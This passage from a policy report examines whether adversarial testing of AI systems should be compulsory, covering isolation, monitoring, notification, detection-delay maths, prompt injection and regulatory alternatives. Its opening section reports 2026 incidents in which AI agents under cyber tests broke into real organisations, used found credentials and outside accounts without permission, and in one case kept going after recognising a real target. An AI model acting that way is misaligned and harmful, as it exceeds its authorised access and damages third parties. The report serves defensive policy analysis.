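Cyber capability tests differ from the adversarial tests described so far because the AI system is the attacker, not the target. Testers give an agent a simulated network and measure how far it can break in, often with the agent's safeguards switched off to show its full ability. The main accidents of 2026 happened in cyber capability tests.

OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack in an August 2026 technical report. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have also published accounts of accidents in the test environments of outside organizations, including the firm Irregular and the UK's AISI.

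| Test | What happened outside it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test, July | Agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic's tests in an outside environment, from April | Claude models got into the systems of three organisations | Anthropic searched its old test records after OpenAI's disclosure |
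| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | A model broke into a real website and used credentials it found | Irregular investigated and told OpenAI on 29 July |
| AISI's tests, from 25 July | Models used outside accounts and services without permission | AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July |

Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. Cases at an outside testing firm also involved models from Meta and Google.

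The Anthropic cases were rare. According to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), six of 141,006 test runs were involved, and four of those six affected the same organisation. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic found them because it had kept the records and searched all of them.

Two of the three organisations that Claude models breached during cyber tests hadn't noticed, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Anthropic suspended its cyber tests on 23 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July, about three months after the earliest case. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but another carried on after recognising this.

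AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It identified 19 events in which the agents went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company's Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions. AISI stopped the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but by then the tests had been running for three days. It told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August.

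Both companies stress that the safeguards on their public products weren't fully in place during these tests. That matters to their customers, but it didn't help the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

These accidents are a weak argument against sending hostile emails to an assistant in a dummy inbox, where it has no reason to attack anybody and can't reach real people. Tests with the AI as the target can still cause harm if they use real accounts, such as by making the assistant send genuine documents to a stranger. The two kinds of test overlap when testers check whether a jailbroken model will hack.

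Outside testing creates another risk, because every organisation with access to an unreleased model is one more place it could be stolen from. METR divides information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Attackers still stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

### What a testing duty should say about safety

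After the accidents, OpenAI announced a review of how it and outside testers agree on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. A law that requires capability tests should cover the same subjects, because a testing firm that takes precautions at its own expense may lose business to one that doesn't.

**Isolation.** The tester should have to check before each run that the environment can't reach anything outside it. Telling the model that it has no internet access isn't enough, since Irregular's models had been told this. Simulated targets need names that can't belong to anyone. One of Irregular's fictional targets happened to have a name that matched a real website. Some tests, like AISI's, need internet access to be realistic, so a complete ban would make them less informative. The duty could allow access to a written list of outside services and require the tester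 to explain the limits to the agent. AISI thinks the lack of such an explanation may have contributed to its accident.

**Monitoring.** Someone should watch what leaves the environment during the test, with alerts for anything unexpected. The tester should keep complete logs for a fixed period, perhaps two years, because a sample of the logs would probably have missed all of Anthropic's cases.

A test should stop as soon as the AI agent contacts a system outside the agreed list, even if no one yet knows whether the contact did damage. Testers can't rely on the agent to stop itself, so the testing requirement should call for a named person with the authority to stop the test at any hour. A bank's control group has similar authority over test attacks on the bank's live systems.

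**Notification.** The affected organisation should hear first, because it may need to change passwords or check its data. A deadline of 24 hours after the tester identifies the organisation would be demanding but reasonable, and the first message could be short. The model's developer and the regulator should hear next, and then other developers who use the same test environment. The duty to notify should also cover tests before release, because it is doubtful whether the EU's reporting rules do.

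The contract should also settle who pays for any damage. If the developer switches off the safeguards and the testing firm fails to isolate the agent, each can blame the other while the victim waits for compensation.

The precautions should depend on what the system can do. The email assistant may need only dummy accounts, a block on mail to real addresses, and a person who can end the test. Applying the full set of rules to every small company with a chatbot would mostly discourage testing.

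## Should continuous adversarial testing be compulsory?

None of the main AI laws requires the owner of an ordinary product, such as the email assistant in the earlier examples, to keep running adversarial tests on it for as long as people use it. Supporters of such a duty usually call for "continuous" testing, which can mean scheduled tests, tests after each important change, or automated attacks that run constantly.

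### Three versions of the proposal

A calendar rule requires the owner to test at fixed intervals, such as yearly or monthly. An inspector can verify compliance by checking the test dates. But a company that tests every January and gives its assistant a web browser in February can sell the two together, untested, for eleven months.

A change rule requires the owner to test the system whenever it makes a significant change, such as replacing the model or adding a tool. New weaknesses are likely to appear at these points, but someone has to decide which changes are significant. If every update requires a four-week test, a company may delay an update that fixes a security flaw, so the rule should let it release urgent fixes first and test them afterwards. A change rule also doesn't trigger a test when attackers invent a new method but the system stays the same.

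An always-on rule would require a program to attack a copy of the system day and night, much as OpenAI's automated attacker does with the Atlas browser. This can deal with changes to the system and new attack methods, provided that engineers keep improving the attacker. But a company could run a weak attacker for years and truthfully report millions of failed attacks, so an inspector would have to judge how good the attacker is as well as confirm that it was running.

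Policy documents and sellers of testing don't always make clear which version they mean. The UAE Government's *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence* lists "continuous monitoring, testing" among the defences against attacks on AI, which could describe any of the three. Stephens, in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, means that a company repeatedly finds, confirms, ranks and fixes weaknesses as its prompts, tools and permissions change. A statute that required "continuous testing" without defining it would leave companies, and later the courts, to decide which version it meant.

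### The case for a mandate

Owners of AI systems replace models and add tools every few months, and attacks change as attackers share the methods that work, so a clean test result in January is weak evidence that a system is secure in July. Many companies don't seem to keep up. In a survey of 303 security leaders in early 2026 by HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, 94% said their organisations had added AI systems in the past year, but only 66% said that most of their AI systems go through formal security testing. The figures don't show how often or how thoroughly those organisations test.

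Buyers also can't tell how secure a product is. If two companies sell email assistants with the same features at the same price, and only one pays experts to attack its product, that company can't charge more for the testing and may eventually stop paying for it. Economists describe a similar problem with used cars, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay extra for a good one. A testing mandate solves this only if buyers learn something about the results, which they won't if the reports go only to a regulator.

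The third argument is that much of the harm falls on people who never chose the product. If a planted email makes the assistant forward documents about a takeover, the target company suffers too, although it may never have heard of the assistant. Suppose a test costs the owner €30,000 and prevents an expected €20,000 of losses to the owner and €100,000 to everyone else. The test is worth doing, but an owner who counts only their own losses won't pay for it.

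### Who wants continuous testing

Many of the people who argue for continuous testing sell it. Stephens, whose article appears on HackerOne's website, founded a consultancy that attacks its clients' systems. Synack, another testing company, argues in *America's AI Action Plan Is About Speed* that even quarterly tests can't keep up with systems that change every week. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy*, a sponsored article from the time of President Biden's AI order, calls annual tests "insufficient". These articles mostly advise companies to buy more testing rather than ask governments to require it, but a legal requirement would bring the sellers many new customers.

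Their financial interest is a reason to look closely at their numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong. Stephens reports that 84% of the organisations in the HackerOne survey had experienced "AI-related attacks or vulnerabilities" within a year. That category includes hallucinations and flaws that nobody had exploited, which helps explain why the figure is so much higher than the one in five in IBM's survey. He also reports that attacks and costs rise as organisations use more AI systems, even when they also use more testing methods. Larger organisations may have more to attack and more people to notice attacks, but the survey provides no evidence that buying more kinds of test reduces the number of attacks.

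Some advocates of compulsory testing don't sell it. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes requiring the largest developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators regularly, and run regular red-team exercises against their own security. It has since turned these ideas into a draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has interests too, since the bill would bind its main rivals and override some state laws. The proposal is also narrower than the sellers' because it covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. An email assistant that leaks one company's documents would fall outside it.

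U.S. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review powerful models before release and after substantial modifications. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, may go further. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state's November recommendations include "ongoing oversight requirements" for developers.

The political record suggests that a broad mandate would struggle to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills on advanced AI have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice have become law. The political mood may change when Democrats take control of Congress, since they plan to introduce many AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

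### How much sooner would frequent tests find a flaw?

Suppose the email assistant has a flaw. Its owner tests it every T months, and each test has a probability d of finding the flaw. The flaw can appear at any time between two tests, so the average wait for the next test is T/2. It takes 1/d tests on average to find the flaw, and each test after the first adds another T months. The mean delay between the flaw's appearance and its discovery is therefore

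T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

If each test has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, the mean delay is 18 months with annual tests and 1.5 months with monthly ones. The table gives the mean delay in months for other values.

| Chance that one test finds the flaw | Annual tests | Quarterly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 18 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 114 | 28.5 | 9.5 |

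Replacing an annual test with monthly ones cuts the delay in finding flaws to a twelfth, but only if each monthly test is as good as the annual one. They may not be, because a company that pays experts for four weeks a year is unlikely to pay them for 48. But frequent tests don't have to be very good to be useful. A monthly test that finds only about 13% of flaws has the same average delay as an annual test that finds 90%.

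A change rule works better against flaws introduced by the owner's updates, as long as the test comes before the release. At d = 0.5, half of these flaws never reach users. If the owner updates the assistant every three months and tests each new version, the mean delay is T(1/d − 1), or 3 months, compared with 4.5 months for quarterly tests timed independently of the updates.

All these figures assume that each test has an independent chance of finding the flaw. That isn't true if a company runs the same list of attacks every month, because a list that doesn't expose the flaw in January probably won't in February either. Suppose each list has a 50% chance of containing an attack that reliably exposes the flaw, and the company writes a new list only once a year. The mean delay with monthly tests then rises from 1.5 months to nearly ten. If the company never writes a new list, half the flaws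 stay hidden until somebody else finds them.

Repeating old attacks is useful because a language model's answers vary, so an attack that rarely works may fail in January and succeed in February. It also catches flaws that return after an update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends two stages for this reason. First, people or programs explore the system for new attacks. Then the company adds some of the successful ones to the set it re-runs after later changes. Re-running old attacks is much cheaper than exploring, so a company that only has to report how many tests it ran will mostly re-run old ones. A mandate should therefore require a minimum amount of exploration.

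Finding a flaw doesn't remove it either. If a repair takes six months, testing weekly instead of monthly reduces the average time a flaw stays open from 7.5 months to about 6.3. Shortening the repair by two months would reduce it more.

### Objections and replies

Companies can end up running compulsory tests for show. Feffer and colleagues raised this worry in 2024, asking in their paper's title whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Majumdar and colleagues cite the paper to support their point that the field had no agreed scope, structure or criteria for assessing a test. Later work has filled some of these gaps. The EU's Code of Practice describes the skills, access and time that testers need, and researchers have worked out what a published attack success rate must include to be comparable with others. But clearer criteria also make it easier for a reluctant company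 to work out the least it can do to pass. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which proposes red teaming for companies' AI strategies, warns that a finding "does not establish compliance, safety, or legality".

Supporters of a mandate can reply that testing done for show is easier to detect when the company must log every attempt. An inspector could hire an independent tester for a week and compare the results with the log. If the tester quickly finds serious flaws that the company missed all year, the company's testing was probably for show.

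Majumdar and colleagues also complain that red teams attack finished models and neglect broader questions, such as whether a product needs AI at all or what will happen to its stored data when it shuts down. A mandate could narrow the focus further, because attacks on a model are easy to count. Drafters can partly avoid this by requiring tests of the whole system, including its inbox, tools and permissions. The broader questions are harder to put into law, because an inspector can check a log of attacks more easily than whether a meeting about the need for AI was an honest discussion.

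Companies may also obey a testing law in ways that defeat its purpose. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", conduct somewhere between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. Yew and colleagues think an AI company could have a person approve each of its system's suggestions, then argue that the system has no autonomy and so isn't covered by the AI Act. The person's approval might not reduce the danger much, since people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

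Companies could also get around a testing mandate by dividing one large change into ten small ones, none of which triggers a test, or by letting testers attack a version with fewer permissions than customers use. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documented avoision of the AI Act so far, so these tactics are predictions. The rule could address most of them by adding up small changes, requiring tests with the permissions that customers actually grant, and setting a date by which every system needs a new test. But each addition makes the rule longer and more expensive for companies that had no intention of evading it.

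The cost to small firms is a serious objection, but the data on it are poor. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. Both figures are upper estimates, and they cover all the Act's duties, most of which have nothing to do with attacks. Still, a fixed price is harder on a small firm. A €50,000 annual test would take 5% of revenue at a company that earns €1 million a year, and 0.005% at one that earns €1 billion.

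Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because a company with five employees can run an assistant that reads a hospital's mail. It would be better to make the duty depend on what the system can do, and to let small firms rely on their suppliers' tests of the model so that they only have to test what they have added. Governments could also pay for some of the testing. MeriTalk reports that US Senate appropriators have proposed at least $5 million for AI-enabled penetration tests, red teaming and automated assessments at civilian agencies. A similar fund could help small firms whose products handle sensitive data.

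Critics can also point out that there is no agreed pass mark. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that an auditor could reproduce a measured attack success rate. Lempinen and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that most testing frameworks treat each run as an isolated event, although results should be combined across runs because the systems behave randomly. A strict pass mark would also take many attempts to check, since showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts requires about 30,000 failed attempts in a row. However, a mandate can work without a pass mark. Britain's CBEST tests of banks end in a repair plan rather than a grade. A law could also make each company choose its own limit before the test and defend it afterwards. Companies would choose generous limits, but a regulator that saw those of fifty similar products could challenge the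 most generous ones.

### Would limiting permissions do more?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, which raises the question of why anyone should pay to keep looking for it. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in a conventional program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so he wants ordinary code to limit what they can do.

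One limit he recommends comes from an exchange between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. Under it, when a model reads something from an outsider, its permissions drop to the outsider's. A stranger isn't allowed to search the company's files, so the email assistant can't search them either once it has read the stranger's email. The planted instructions may still fool the model, but it can do little to carry them out.

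Limits like this also need far less testing. A permission check in ordinary code should block the search every time, so testers can try each route a few times instead of thousands. The history of SQL injection, the older database flaw, also supports David C. By his account, those attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of leaks had led to better defaults and approaches. Testers had been finding the flaw for years before that.

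However, permission limits also make assistants less useful. An assistant that can't open company files after reading a customer's email, for example, can't look up the customer's order. Owners will make exceptions to keep the product useful, and attackers will look for them. Owners can also set up the limits wrongly. In the EchoLeak case, data left through an address that the page's own security policy allowed. Testing is a good way to find such mistakes. If a legislator could require only permission limits or only continuous testing, the limits would probably prevent more harm, at least for assistants that read strangers' messages. A legislator could require both, but a company with a fixed security budget has to divide it between them every year, and a testing mandate would shift money towards tests.

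### Alternatives to a testing mandate

A law could require particular design features directly. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* explains that ETSI's European standard already sets requirements for every stage from design to the end of a system's life. In the United States, according to Crowell & Moring, Gottheimer's proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for the secure use of AI agents, with several layers of protection. A design rule prevents some attacks that a test would only discover. But it can become outdated, and an inspector who only reads the design documents won't know whether the protection works.

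Liability rules instead let companies choose how to secure their systems, but can make them pay when those systems cause harm. Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). An owner who expects to pay for outsiders' losses has a reason to buy the €30,000 test in the earlier example, or to spend the money on something that works better.

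But victims can sue only after the harm, and only if they know about it. Someone whose documents leaked through an assistant may never find out how. A small company may also go bankrupt before it has paid everyone. Liability can also create a duty to test that no legislator voted for. Scott Giordano, a lawyer quoted by TechTarget, thinks red teaming is "rapidly becoming a legal standard". If courts come to expect it of any reasonable company, testing becomes compulsory in practice, but companies learn how much is enough only through a series of lawsuits.

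Incident reporting is cheaper than testing and would supply the figures that threat reports lack. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, as Crowell & Moring summarise it, would make developers promptly report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over agents. Reports can't prevent the first attack, and companies can't report attacks they haven't noticed. Still, a regulator that collected incident reports from tested and untested companies could eventually learn whether testing helps, which is a good reason to introduce reporting before compulsory testing or alongside it.

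Insurers could require tests in return for cover or a lower premium. Joey Melo, a red-team specialist at CrowdStrike, predicts that both insurers and regulators will increasingly require testing, although his employer sells such tests. An insurer has a strong incentive to find out which tests reduce losses, because it pays for the losses they fail to prevent. But it needs years of claims to learn this, and attacks on AI are too new to have produced them. One attack on a widely used model could also bring claims from thousands of customers in the same week. Insurers may therefore exclude such attacks from their policies, which would leave victims without compensation and system owners without a discount for testing.

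Procurement conditions can take effect sooner than a statute because a large buyer only has to change its contracts. Baker Botts expects safety testing, incident reporting and security practices to shape future AI contracts, and advises companies to discuss them with their current suppliers. A ministry can ask for the threat model, the number of attempts and the list of repairs. A dental practice that buys the same AI assistant lacks that bargaining power, but it benefits if the supplier sells everyone the tested version.

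### What a drafter has to decide

A government that still wants a testing mandate has to settle at least six points. Most existing rules leave some of them open.

Anthropic proposes to cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These thresholds suit catastrophic risks and spare small firms, but they also exclude almost every company that connects a model to private data. A rule about everyday attacks could instead cover any system with Willison's risky combination of private data, outside material and a way to send data out. To spare hobbyists, it could exempt systems with fewer than, say, 10,000 users unless they handle medical or financial records.

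Anthropic would require a new public report on a model when it is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models, or when a comparable model comes out with materially weaker safeguards. The second trigger would be just as useful for an email assistant, whose owner might remove a confirmation step because customers find it annoying. Adding a new model, tool or data source should also trigger a test, and a fixed date should trigger one if nothing else has. The regulator could also order a test within 30 days when a new attack method starts to spread. Continuous testing is probably worth its cost only for products with many users or dangerous permissions.

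A company that tests its system against an unskilled attacker will nearly always pass. The rule could set a minimum for the attacker's skill and time, such as two experienced testers who know how the defences work and have four weeks to adapt their attacks. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates policies on how precisely they specify red teaming, and its top score requires "specific methodologies and scenarios". Precision helps inspectors, but a statute that named today's methods would still earn the top score years after attackers had switched to new ones. A safer law would set the attacker's skill and time, and leave the methods to guidance that a regulator can update.

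Anthropic would require evaluators to certify their independence and disclose their funding, and suggests paying them from a common industry fund. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the least demanding evaluators. To prevent this, it proposes that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. Random assignment would remove most of the incentive to please the client. But it requires a pool of good evaluators, and Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. For thousands of ordinary products, there may be only enough skilled people for in-house tests with occasional surprise checks by outsiders. More compulsory tests would also create more chances for accidents like those of 2026, so testers should be required to isolate their tests.

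*Who sees the results.* Anthropic would let developers redact trade secrets and dangerous details from public reports, but developers would have to say what kind of material they removed, and the outside evaluator would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. For an email assistant, the regulator could receive everything, while customers are told which version was tested, the threat model, the number of attempts and successes, and any remaining weaknesses. Working attacks should stay private until the system's owner has dealt with them. If customers get no results, they can't use the required tests to compare products.

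Majumdar and colleagues point out that organisations don't need to address every risk a red team identifies, and a duty to fix everything would be impossible to meet for prompt injection. Anthropic's framework would require developers to tell the government which categories of security weakness they had found and their progress on repairs. A stronger rule would set a deadline by which the owner must repair each serious flaw, restrict the system so that the flaw can do little damage, or explain in writing, with a named manager's signature, why the risk is acceptable. If the owner of the email assistant couldn't stop it from obeying planted instructions, he would have to stop it from sending files to strangers or sign a statement accepting the risk.
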